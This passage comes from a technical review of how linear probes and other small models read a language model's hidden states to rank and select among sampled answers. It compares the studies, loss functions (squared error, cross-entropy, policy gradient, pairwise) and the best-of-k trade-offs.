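the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A score that reflects only the difficulty of the question ties on every pair and gets zero.

One question in the study asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Ranking by these probabilities puts the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs, while P(True) does so in five and a linear probe on the model's hidden states does so in all eight.

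The full study used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married, and three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the true answer when no sample contained it. To train the probe, they paired a correct greedy answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at high temperature. The probe ranked answers better than every score based on output probabilities in all twelve combinations of model and fact type. On average its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best such score, but the advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

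Better ranking improved accuracy slightly. Averaged over the three models, the greedy answer was right for 21.2% of questions, the most probable of the 1,000 samples for 22.3%, and the sample that the probe scored highest for 23.7%. An oracle would have reached 44.3%, so the probe achieved about a ninth of the possible improvement over greedy decoding. One reason the gain was small is that a correct answer is returned only if it outscores every wrong candidate. If it beats each of 20 different wrong answers with probability 0.9, and the comparisons are independent, it comes first only 12% of the time.

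The limits of sampling also lowered the probe's accuracy. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, but the model had not produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts. If the true answer had always been among the candidates, the probe's accuracy would have been 32.0%.

Orgad and colleagues had run a smaller version of this test, with 30 sampled answers per question. Each table cell gives three accuracies, for the greedy answer, the most frequent answer, and the answer with the highest probe score.

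| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.62 / 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.63 / 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.66 / 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.83 |

The probe also beat a random choice among the 30 answers in all twelve cases, which a score based only on difficulty could not do. Majority voting, which needs no training or hidden states, was a stronger baseline. The probe did better than majority voting in nine cases, tied in two and did worse in one.

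The probe's advantage came from questions that the model usually got wrong. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. The probe picked "Blaenavon". On trivia questions of this type, where one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once, the probe found the right answer 53% of the time, while a majority vote scores zero by definition. When the model was mostly right, however, the probe's accuracy was 89%, compared with 99% for a majority vote. Majority voting is no use for free-form programs or replies because they seldom repeat word for word, so there are fewer alternatives to the probe in those settings.

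Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop a reasoning model at the first intermediate answer that scored above 0.85. This saved 24% of the tokens, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. The result is weaker evidence that the probe can rank answers, because a score that only reflected how easy a problem was could also save tokens by stopping early on easy problems.

### Other tasks

A probe trained on one task may fail on another. When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the nine data sets it had not seen, most AUC values were above 0.5, but a score computed from the output logits, which requires no hidden states, usually did as well. The probes had a clear advantage only when the training and test tasks required similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions. Even these results may be too favourable, because Orgad and colleagues counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7. They reasoned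 that a reversed signal is still a signal, but a selector that relied on one would return the worst candidates.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning models. Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH worked almost as well on each other's problems as on their own. On the logic puzzles, the GSM8K probe fell to 0.56, compared with 0.67 for a probe trained on the puzzles. Calibration worsened more than ranking. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the calibration error rose from 0.10 to between 0.25 and 0.31 for probes trained on other datasets, even where the AUC held up. Best-of-$k$ can still work with poorly calibrated scores, but in softmax selection badly scaled scores have an effect like that of a badly chosen $\beta$.

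### Which layer to read

Orgad and colleagues got their best results from middle and later layers. Li and colleagues used hidden states from layer 26 of Code Llama's 32 and note that probes usually do best at an intermediate layer. Early layers are probably less useful because they have had little opportunity to combine information from different positions, so they represent individual words better than the answer as a whole. The last layer is probably less useful because it feeds the prediction of the next token, which at the end of a completion may be only a line break or an end marker and has little to do with whether the answer was right.

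This tendency has clear exceptions. Zhang and colleagues used the last layer throughout and still got usable probes. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) trained small networks to match exam questions with answer options, using vectors from frozen models. With one of these models, accuracy was 47.1% using the last layer and 37.0% using the middle layer, though each figure comes from a single run. The safest course is to train a probe on every layer and choose among them using held-out questions, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

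### What a successful probe proves

A probe that predicts correctness from hidden states shows that the two are correlated, but not that the model uses the information. A network can compute something as a by-product without it affecting the output, and a probe would still detect it. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change its internal computation and see whether its behaviour changes.

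*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained on CountDown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) was enough to stop the model from checking its own solutions. This is causal evidence, but for one narrow task. To select answers, a Q-probe needs only a correlation that holds on new prompts. Causal evidence matters more for the claim that a model "knows" its answer is wrong, which probing alone cannot establish.

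A probe can also succeed through its own capacity to fit data. With 4,096 inputs and a constant term, a linear probe can fit any set of labels on up to 4,097 examples, unless the examples have a special arrangement, such as three on one line. Accuracy on the training data is therefore weak evidence of what the hidden states represent, and even accuracy on new data may come from a shortcut. To test for this, researchers use control tasks, which keep the hidden states but replace the real labels with meaningless ones that follow a fixed rule, such as a random label for each distinct answer. A probe can do well on new examples of such a task only by memorising which answer has which label. If it scores nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its success on the real task is also weak evidence of what the hidden states represent.

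Mantha ran two related checks on medical exam data, where 64.5% of the training questions share their correct answer with another question. A method can therefore do better than chance by favouring common answers. A baseline that did not use the question, and always picked the option that had most often been correct in training, scored 28.1%, compared with 25.0% for chance and 46.0% for the best trained system. When Mantha paired questions with the options of other questions, accuracy fell to chance, as it should if the system depends on the match between question and answer.

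A probe can also take the opposite shortcut and rely only on the question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Seo and colleagues that attributes much of the accuracy reported for probes to superficial patterns in the questions. It also cites Chi and colleagues, who found that when a model recalls a wrong fact, its internal states look like those behind a correct answer. If so, confident mistakes are the hardest for a probe to catch, though the Welsh town example shows that a probe sometimes catches them.

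### Whose hidden states are needed

These findings suggest that a model's hidden states contain information about its own answers that other models' hidden states lack. If the probe depended on such information, it would have to read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by using one model's hidden states to predict whether another model's answers were correct. They used three models of similar size, an embedding model (which turns a text into a single vector for search and comparison), three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

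On the full test sets, a model's own states had no clear advantage. One reason is that different models tend to fail on the same questions. In this study they agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own states predicted its correctness about 5% better for factual questions, but no better for mathematical ones. This makes sense because whether a model remembers a fact depends on its own training, whereas any capable reader can see that a mathematical problem is hard.

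*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It trained a language model to predict the correctness of many models, and that model did as well on the others as on itself. But the probes of Ashuach and colleagues take only the question as input, so they give every answer to it the same score. Their results on predicting success may therefore not carry over to ranking answers to the same question.

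Li and colleagues tested ranking on programs from gpt-3.5-turbo, but had to use another model's hidden states. They sampled 48 programs per problem and trained linear probes on the hidden states that Code Llama 70B computed from each program. In a second experiment they used text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI embedding model probably trained for retrieval (finding texts relevant to a query). They trained the probes only on MBPP problems, so HumanEval, the 164-problem benchmark introduced with Codex, tests whether the probes work on a different benchmark. The ranges cover results from three training losses.

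| Selection from gpt-3.5-turbo's samples | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample (pass@1) | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Greedy completion | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe on Code Llama 70B states | 0.68 to 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Linear probe on the retrieval embedding | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Three-layer probe on the retrieval embedding | 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Oracle (pass@48) | 0.80 | 0.81 |

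Every probe using Code Llama's hidden states beat random selection on both benchmarks, so ranking programs does not require the generator's own hidden states. The gains were modest, and on HumanEval two of the three probes did worse than the greedy completion. The third beat it by 0.05, or about eight problems.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gains were smaller than with Code Llama 7B reading its own programs. The stronger model left less room for improvement, and another model's states are probably less informative. Dividing each gain by the difference between pass@1 and pass@48 helps to separate the two. With the loss that optimises selection directly, using another model's states achieved about 27% of the available gain on MBPP and 15% on HumanEval, compared with 36% and 19% for Code Llama 7B's own states. Most of the difference in raw gains therefore comes from there being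 less room for improvement, although a ten times larger reader may have hidden part of the disadvantage of using another model's states. Li and colleagues did not score the same samples with both the generator's states and another model's, which would be a cleaner test.

Not every representation of the text works, as the retrieval embedding shows. On HumanEval, linear probes trained on it did no better than picking at random. Three-layer probes gained a little on MBPP but did worse than random on HumanEval, so what they had learned did not transfer. Li and colleagues suspect that the causes are the embedding model's small size and its training for retrieval, which does not suit this use. Retrieval needs texts on the same subject to have similar vectors, and all 48 attempts at a programming problem share a subject. A single wrong comparison can make a program fail its tests while hardly changing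 what the program is about. This may also explain why the embedding model in the study by Ashuach and colleagues did nearly as well as the others, since its task was to recognise hard questions, and a question's subject helps indicate how hard it is.

For code, the useful information seems to come largely from having a capable model read the program. Factual answers may be different, because the model reading them must also have learned the facts. Someone who pays for API access to a generator can probe any open model as it reads the output, and can choose one stronger than the generator.

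Using a second model's hidden states removes much of the probe's advantage in computation. When the probe uses the generator's own states, scoring adds almost no computation to sampling. With a second model's states, the user has to run that large model over all 48 completions, as with a reward model of the same size. This takes less time than generating the text, because a transformer can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. The saving in training remains, since the second model stays frozen and the probe trains in seconds.

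## How the probe is trained

The training data for a Q-probe consists of prompts, several completions of each prompt that the frozen model has sampled, and a reward for each completion. A program runs the model over every completion once and stores the hidden state $h(x,a)$. The model then has no further part in the training, which only has to find the coefficients $\theta$ of the linear score

$$Q(x,a)=\theta\cdot h(x,a).$$

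A loss measures how badly a given $\theta$ does on the training data, and training lowers it in small steps. Li and colleagues tried three losses for data with rewards and two for data with preferences. The choice matters even for such a small function. The linear probe that raised Code Llama 7B's pass rate on MBPP to 46% was trained with the best of these losses, while the same kind of probe trained with the worst reached only 38%.

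### Predicting the reward

The simplest loss is the squared difference between the score and the reward:

$$L_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(Q(x,a)-r(x,a))^2\big].$$

For a linear probe this is ordinary linear regression. When the reward is always 0 or 1, the probe can instead estimate the probability of success. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss is

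$$L_{CE}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r\log\sigma(Q)+(1-r)\log(1-\sigma(Q))\big].$$

The formula printed in *Q-Probe* lacks the minus sign at the front. Minimising it as printed would give correct programs the lowest scores.

The two losses put $Q$ on different scales. $Q$ estimates the probability of success, $p$, under squared error and the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, under cross-entropy. The selection rule divides $Q$ by $\beta$, so the scale affects the choice. If one program has a 50% chance of passing and another has a 40% chance, a squared-error probe scores them 0.1 apart, and with $\beta=0.1$ the better program is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. A cross-entropy probe scores them 0.41 apart, which makes the better program about 58 times as likely to be chosen at the same $\beta$.

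### The prompt-difficulty problem

Both losses judge each completion separately, without regard to which prompt it answers. Let $p(x)$ be the average reward of the base model's completions of $x$, and $\bar Q(x)$ the probe's average score for them. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\bar Q(x)-p(x))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[\big((Q-\bar Q)-(r-p)\big)^2\big].$$

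This follows from writing $Q-r$ as the sum of the two inner expressions and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from each prompt's averages have mean zero. The first part measures how well the probe predicts the difficulty of each prompt. The second measures how well it tracks differences between completions of the same prompt, and only these differences affect selection.

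The example that showed the weakness of AUC also applies to squared error and cross-entropy. It has two equally common prompts, which the model answers correctly 90% and 10% of the time. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a cross-entropy of 0.69. A probe that outputs 0.9 for every answer to the first prompt and 0.1 for every answer to the second has a squared error of 0.09 and a cross-entropy of 0.33, but it still selects among answers to the same prompt no better than chance, because it gives them all the same score.

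Another probe could score every correct answer exactly 1 higher than every wrong answer to the same prompt, but have an average score of 0.5 on both prompts. Its highest-scoring answer would be correct whenever there is a correct answer. Its squared error would be 0.16, so by this measure it would be worse than the useless probe.

Fitting differences in difficulty between prompts can also make the probe rank answers wrongly. Suppose the hidden state contains only the answer's length. On the easy prompt, wrong answers have length 1 and correct ones length 2. On the hard prompt, wrong answers have length 4 and correct ones length 5. Within each prompt, the longer answer is better, but most long answers are failed attempts at the hard prompt. The best-fitting line therefore slopes downwards, by 0.27 per unit of length, and the probe ranks every wrong answer above every correct answer to the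 same prompt. The table shows the average reward when the highest-scoring answer is chosen and ties are broken at random.

| Probe | Squared error | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty only | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perfect ranking, no difficulty | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Line fitted to length | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

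With the last probe, drawing more samples lowers the reward, because a single wrong answer among them is enough to win.

Squared error causes problems only when the probe can't fit every reward, since a probe that predicted every reward exactly would also select perfectly. A linear function trained on a few hundred prompts usually can't fit them all.

### Optimising the selection directly

The third loss is built from the selection rule itself. Draw a group of $k$ completions of one prompt, with scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$ and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, and let $\rho_i$ be the probability that softmax selection picks completion $i$, which is proportional to $\exp(s_i/\beta)$. Li and colleagues call their loss an importance-weighted policy gradient:

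$$L_{PG}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1\,\rho_1\,].$$

They derive it using importance sampling. The expected reward of the selection policy $\pi_k$ equals the average of $r\,\pi_k/p_0$ over samples from the base model, and they replace the ratio $\pi_k/p_0$ with $\rho$. They describe this as an approximation that becomes exact as $k$ goes to infinity, but as written it cannot, because the $\rho_i$ in a group add up to 1. Their average is therefore $1/k$, which shrinks towards zero, while the ratio $\pi_k/p_0$ averages 1 under the base distribution for every $k$.

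Multiplying by $k$ repairs this, and the result is exact at any $k$. The procedure returns a completion $a$ if one of the $k$ positions holds $a$ and the softmax picks that position. Each position holds $a$ with probability $p_0(a\mid x)$, and there are $k$ of them, so

$$\frac{\pi_k(a\mid x)}{p_0(a\mid x)}=k\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\rho_1\mid a_1=a\,].$$

The loss has an equally simple meaning. The model draws all $k$ samples in the same way, so $\mathbb{E}[r_i\rho_i]$ is the same for every $i$. The sum of these terms is the expected reward of the selected completion, $J_k$. Therefore

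$$J_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^k r_i\rho_i\Big]=k\,\mathbb{E}[r_1\rho_1],\qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{PG}=-\frac{J_k}{k}.$$

The paper includes neither derivation, but both need only the lines above. Minimising $L_{PG}$ maximises the expected reward of drawing $k$ completions and choosing one by softmax, where $k$ is the size of the training groups. The missing factor only rescales the loss. It should hardly affect the experiments, because Li and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which largely corrects for the overall size of the gradient.

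Li and colleagues also subtract a baseline $b$, the mean reward of the whole dataset, from every reward. In reinforcement learning this is a standard way to reduce noise. If every member of a group takes its turn as $a_1$, however, the baseline has no effect here. Since the $\rho_i$ add up to 1,

$$\sum_i\rho_i(r_i-b)=\sum_i\rho_i r_i-b,$$

and subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged.

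### Why difficulty cancels

Write $G=\sum_j\rho_jr_j$ for a group's expected reward. The derivative of $\rho_j$ with respect to $s_i$ is $\rho_j(\mathbf 1\{i=j\}-\rho_i)/\beta$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial s_i}=\frac{\rho_i\,(r_i-G)}{\beta}.$$

Training raises the scores of completions that do better than the group's current expected reward and lowers the scores of those that do worse. Added up over the group, these derivatives come to zero. For a linear probe the gradient is

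$$\nabla_\theta G=\frac1\beta\sum_i\rho_i(r_i-G)\,h_i.$$

Each hidden state can be split into a part $c_x$ shared by all completions of the prompt and a part $d_i$ specific to that completion. The shared part drops out because its coefficient is the sum that equals zero. The prompt's subject and difficulty, so far as they appear in $c_x$, therefore do not affect what the probe learns. In the example with lengths, the correct answer is longer than the wrong one in every mixed group, so this loss would give length a positive coefficient and rank the answers correctly.

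Because of the cancellation, a group contributes nothing if all its completions have the same reward, since every $r_i$ then equals $G$. With groups of ten, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gives a group with mixed rewards 65% of the time, but a problem that it solves 1% of the time does so only 9.6% of the time. Squared error and cross-entropy use every label, including those from problems the model always or never solves, and some of what the probe learns from those problems may help it rank answers to others. Another weakness is that a correct completion that scores far below the rest of its group has a tiny $\rho_i$, so it receives almost no correction even though it needs the most.

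### Learning from preferences

Preference data pairs a preferred reply $a_w$ with a rejected reply $a_l$ to the same prompt. Li and colleagues put the score $Q$ into the Bradley-Terry model in place of the hidden reward and minimise

$$L_{QP}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(Q(x,a_w)-Q(x,a_l)\big)\big].$$

For a linear probe, the difference of scores is $\theta\cdot(h_w-h_l)$. Training is therefore ordinary logistic regression on differences between hidden states, and the subtraction removes whatever the two replies share. The gradient is largest for pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, so this loss avoids the weakness caused by the factor $\rho_i$.

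The formula assumes that both replies come from the base model. In the experiments, Li and colleagues instead trained the probe on 40,067 pairs of replies from three public preference datasets, so the training replies differed from the ones the probe later ranked.

They also derived a variant modelled on DPO and did not find it useful. It replaces the difference of scores by $\alpha(\rho_w-\rho_l)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant and both replies belong to the same group. DPO itself compares the logarithms of probability ratios. With logarithms, the shared denominator would cancel and leave

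$$\log\rho_w-\log\rho_l=\frac{Q(x,a_w)-Q(x,a_l)}{\beta},$$

which leads back to the pairwise loss with a rescaled score. Without them, and with only the two replies in the group, the difference is $\tanh\big((Q(x,a_w)-Q(x,a_l))/2\beta\big)$. This function flattens out when the rejected reply scores much higher than the preferred one, so the worst mistakes barely affect training. That may be why the variant failed, though Li and colleagues give no reason.

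### Comparing the losses

For the main test, Li and colleagues trained probes on Code Llama 7B's hidden states for 464 MBPP problems. Each batch held 1,000 programs, which for the policy-gradient loss meant ten programs for each of 100 problems. At test time, each probe chose among 48 samples. The table also includes results on HumanEval, using the same probes, and on GSM8K, using new probes trained on 7,473 problems. The last two columns split the earlier gpt-3.5-turbo results by loss.

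| Selection | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K | MBPP, gpt-3.5 | HumanEval, gpt-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Squared error | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Policy gradient | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

With Code Llama 7B, the policy-gradient loss scored highest on all three benchmarks. It beat cross-entropy by 0.06 on MBPP, or about 30 of the 500 test problems, and by 0.02 on the other two. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the two losses tied on MBPP, and cross-entropy was ahead by about ten problems on HumanEval. A stronger generator may produce fewer groups that contain both right and wrong programs, which would give the policy-gradient loss less training signal, but nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

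The policy-gradient loss also needed fewer training problems. Li and colleagues drew ten random subsets of each size, and this loss beat the others at every size. With 50 problems it reached about 0.40 on MBPP, as much as cross-entropy achieved with all 464. If each problem has 200 sampled programs, as in the paper's analysis of its training set, 50 problems supply 10,000 labelled programs.

The losses differed most clearly as the number of samples $k$ grew. With the policy-gradient loss, reward kept rising, though more and more slowly. With squared error and cross-entropy, it rose from 0.29 for a single sample to a peak, then declined slightly to 0.38 and 0.40 respectively at 48 samples. Scores that are too high for some wrong programs would explain this decline, since a larger batch is more likely to contain such a program. The preference probe behaved more like the policy-gradient one.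 Its win rate made most of its gain by about five samples and rose slowly after that.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt difficulty. For each training problem, they plotted the probe's average score against the base model's pass rate. The relationship was steeper for the probes trained with squared error and cross-entropy than for the one trained with the policy-gradient loss, so those two probes used more of their limited capacity to distinguish hard problems from easy ones. The plot fits this explanation well, but it does not show how much of the gap in reward is due to this effect.

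The scale of the scores is another possible cause. The policy-gradient loss adjusts their size to suit $\beta$, while squared error ties them to the range of the reward. If a squared-error probe's scores for one problem differ by only a few hundredths, it chooses almost at random when $\beta=0.1$, even if it ranks the programs well. A smaller $\beta$ may therefore remove some of its deficit. But near-random choices would not explain why reward falls as $k$ rises, or the cross-entropy results, because the cross-entropy probe's choices are sharp.

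The policy-gradient method also has a mismatch between training and use. $L_{PG}$ equals $-J_k/k$ for the group size used in training, so the probe was trained to choose among ten programs but then had to choose among 48. This matters most for problems where a large $k$ is most useful. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 38% of groups of 48 contain both right and wrong programs, four times the share for groups of ten. Training on larger groups would take little extra compute, since the hidden states are already stored.

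### Later comparisons

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, ran a cleaner comparison with a small transformer that reads hidden states from several points in a solution. They kept the architecture and training samples fixed, changed only the loss, and used the trained models to select among eight solutions generated by Qwen3-1.7B. The three losses were cross-entropy, a pairwise loss that required every correct solution to outscore every wrong one, and ListMLE, which fits a complete ordering of the candidates.

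| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K within-problem AUC | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 within-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 85.9% ± 0.6 | 0.718 | 66.9% ± 0.9 | 0.620 |
| ListMLE | 84.6% ± 1.4 | 0.694 | 66.7% ± 1.4 | 0.614 |
| Cross-entropy | 83.9% ± 0.5 | 0.687 | 66.6% ± 2.2 | 0.587 |

On GSM8K the pairwise loss beat cross-entropy by two points, much more than the variation between training runs. On MATH-500 the accuracies were indistinguishable. Li and Zhu suggest that ListMLE performs worse because it imposes an order on solutions that are equally correct.

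In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about verifiers that are full language models. They hypothesise that a pairwise loss is strictly easier to optimise because the verifier only has to get relative quality right.

*Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against a large advantage for training on comparisons between answers. It trains two rankers of about 0.3 million parameters on hidden states. One judges each answer separately and uses a cross-entropy loss. The other takes ten answers together, and its loss compares a softmax over their scores with a target that divides the probability equally among the correct ones. Across three models and three tasks, the group loss did better in five cases and cross-entropy in four. The largest gap was 2.2 percentage points,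 on a function-calling task with Llama 3.1 8B, and no other gap exceeded 0.6. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the group ranker also lets the answers interact in a transformer block. But a large advantage for comparing answers would probably have shown up.

The loss may matter most when the probe has little capacity, which would reconcile these results. Both rankers in *Language Ranker* receive the prompt's hidden state as a separate input and have nonlinear layers, so they may be able to represent both difficulty and relative quality. A linear probe has to combine them in a single weighted sum. *HSRM* does not fully fit this explanation, since its reader has two million parameters and still gained from the pairwise loss on GSM8K.

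### Shortcuts that remain

Several studies suggest that much of what probes learn is question difficulty when their loss does not remove it. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) found that the accuracy of correctness predictors dropped sharply when they had to rank solutions to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested a probe on questions with both right and wrong answers among ten samples. The probe ranked the answers to these questions better than chance, but on every dataset it did worse than its overall AUC implied. Ranking answers by how often they occurred worked about as well.

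Removing the shared part from the data is simpler than using a new loss. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right. Its probe is the average hidden state of passing attempts minus the average of failing ones. In the later experiments, each problem's average is subtracted from its hidden states before the probe is computed. The same method would work for regression, where subtracting each prompt's average from both the hidden states and the rewards leaves only the second part of the squared error, the part that selection depends on.

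Comparing answers to the same prompt removes only the influence of features those answers share. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Its probe used only the beginning of each answer, before the model had stated a result, and picked the correct answer in 71% of 237 pairs of answers to the same question. But the correct answer stated its result later than the wrong one in 78% of the pairs, and a simple baseline that used only weighted word counts from the same text picked correctly in 76%. The probe may have detected little more than how soon an answer was going to finish. A contrastive loss does not prevent this, because timing differs between the candidates. A selector can still benefit from such a cue if it holds on new prompts.

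Information about a prompt's difficulty is also useful. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) trains a linear model on an embedding of the prompt alone to predict the average reward a language model would earn on it. These predictions help send each prompt to a suitable model at a reasonable cost. A probe trained with $L_{PG}$ or $L_{QP}$ is a poor basis for such decisions, because adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt leaves both losses unchanged. Judging whether the best of the $k$ answers is good enough to show requires a score trained to predict the reward itself.

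### Training the generator for best-of-k

A loss can also account for selection by changing what the generator writes. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model to maximise the reward of the answer that best-of-$k$ returns. Unlike softmax selection, best-of-$k$ selection has no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it abruptly. The paper therefore replaces the best-of-$k$ distribution with a smooth approximation based on how often an answer outscores the model's other answers.

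For rewards of 0 and 1 and a selector that knows them, the calculation is easier. Best-of-$k$ then reaches the sampling ceiling, $1-(1-q)^k$ for a problem that the model solves with probability $q$, and the derivative of this with respect to $q$ is

$$k(1-q)^{k-1}.$$

With 32 samples, raising $q$ from 1% to 2% lifts the chance of success from 28% to 48%, while raising $q$ from 50% to 51% has almost no effect. Training for best-of-$k$ therefore gives much more weight to hard problems than ordinary training does. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a more general form of the same factor, which weights each sample by the probability that all its competitors are strictly worse. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach with distillation, which trains a model to imitate the output of best-of-$k$ so that a single sample is enough. One round of distillation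 can at most match best-of-$k$ from the original model, whereas training for selection improves the samples and keeps the selector.

The best score also depends on how it is used. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a score is optimal for best-of-$k$ if it ranks all answers to a prompt correctly. It also proves that such a score can be worse than a less accurate one for training the generator with reinforcement learning.

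Chow and colleagues raised the best-of-32 accuracy of Gemma 2B on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8% by training the model for selection. Pass@32, which training a probe cannot change, also rose, from 60.0% to 67.0%.

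## Scoring models that read hidden states across the whole answer

A Q-probe scores an answer from a single hidden state. Attention lets the hidden state at the last token draw on the whole answer, but that state mainly serves to predict the next token. Pre-training does not specifically teach a model to preserve information about a mistake in, say, the third step of a calculation until the last token. In the trivia experiment by Orgad and colleagues, the signal was better at the answer itself, a few words before the end of the response, than at the last token.

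A deeper network can combine the numbers in its input vector in more complicated ways, but it cannot recover information the vector lacks. In Li and colleagues' preference experiments, deeper probes overfitted and did worse than the linear one. This result may overstate the risk of using larger probes. Li and colleagues fixed the number of passes over the data, so, as they note, a larger dataset also meant more training. A deeper probe might have done better with early stopping, which ends training once results on held-out data get worse. Later work uses early stopping with much larger scoring models and gives them many more hidden states.

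### A weight for every token

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, use every token and every layer. Their method, SWIFT, joins the hidden states of all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $h_t$ and computes two numbers from it:

$$g_t=\sigma(w_g\cdot h_t+b_g),\qquad r_t=w_r\cdot h_t+b_r.$$

Here $r_t$ is a reward for the token, and $g_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much the token counts. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

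$$R=\frac{\sum_t g_t\,r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and an embedding layer, each producing 4,096 numbers per token, so $h_t$ has 135,168 entries. The scoring model has two coefficients for each entry and two constants, for a total of 270,338 trained parameters. That is 66 times as many as a linear probe on one layer, but far fewer than the seven to thirteen billion in the reward models that Guo and colleagues used for comparison.

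The gate separates SWIFT from a Q-probe. Without it, $R$ would be a plain average of linear scores, which equals the linear score of the average hidden state, so the method would again depend on a single vector. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and each gets a reward of 1 except the token where the mistake shows, which gets −20. The plain average is 0.90, close to the 1 that a faultless answer would get. If the gate is 1 at the mistake and 0.01 everywhere else, the weighted average is −6.0.

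In practice the gate helps, but less than this example suggests. Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT on MATH with three generators and with 4, 16 and 64 samples. Average accuracy over these nine settings was 57.5% with the gate and 54.8% without it, compared with 45.7% for a single sample. The version without the gate, a linear probe on averaged hidden states, therefore provides about three quarters of the improvement.

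Guo and colleagues trained a separate SWIFT model for each combination of generator and dataset, using 6,000 questions with eight sampled answers each. The loss is cross-entropy on whether the final answer is correct, with $R$ in place of the probe's score. With linear Q-probes, this loss did worse on MBPP than one that compares answers to the same prompt. With SWIFT, it did slightly better on MATH than a pairwise loss, which averaged 57.0%, half a point less than cross-entropy.

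SWIFT was almost as accurate when it read only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B. This version has about 33,000 parameters and averaged 74.5% accuracy on three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% for the full version.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version on the output logits alone, for providers that reveal logits but not hidden states. It averaged 52.8% on MATH, and its gain over a single sample was two fifths smaller than that of the hidden-state version. A full set of logits preserves nearly all the information in the last layer's normalised hidden state. The lower accuracy therefore suggests that earlier layers contain useful information that the last one lacks, although vectors as long as the vocabulary may also be harder to learn from. The test used open models, so it does not show how well the method works with the partial logits that a commercial provider might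 return.

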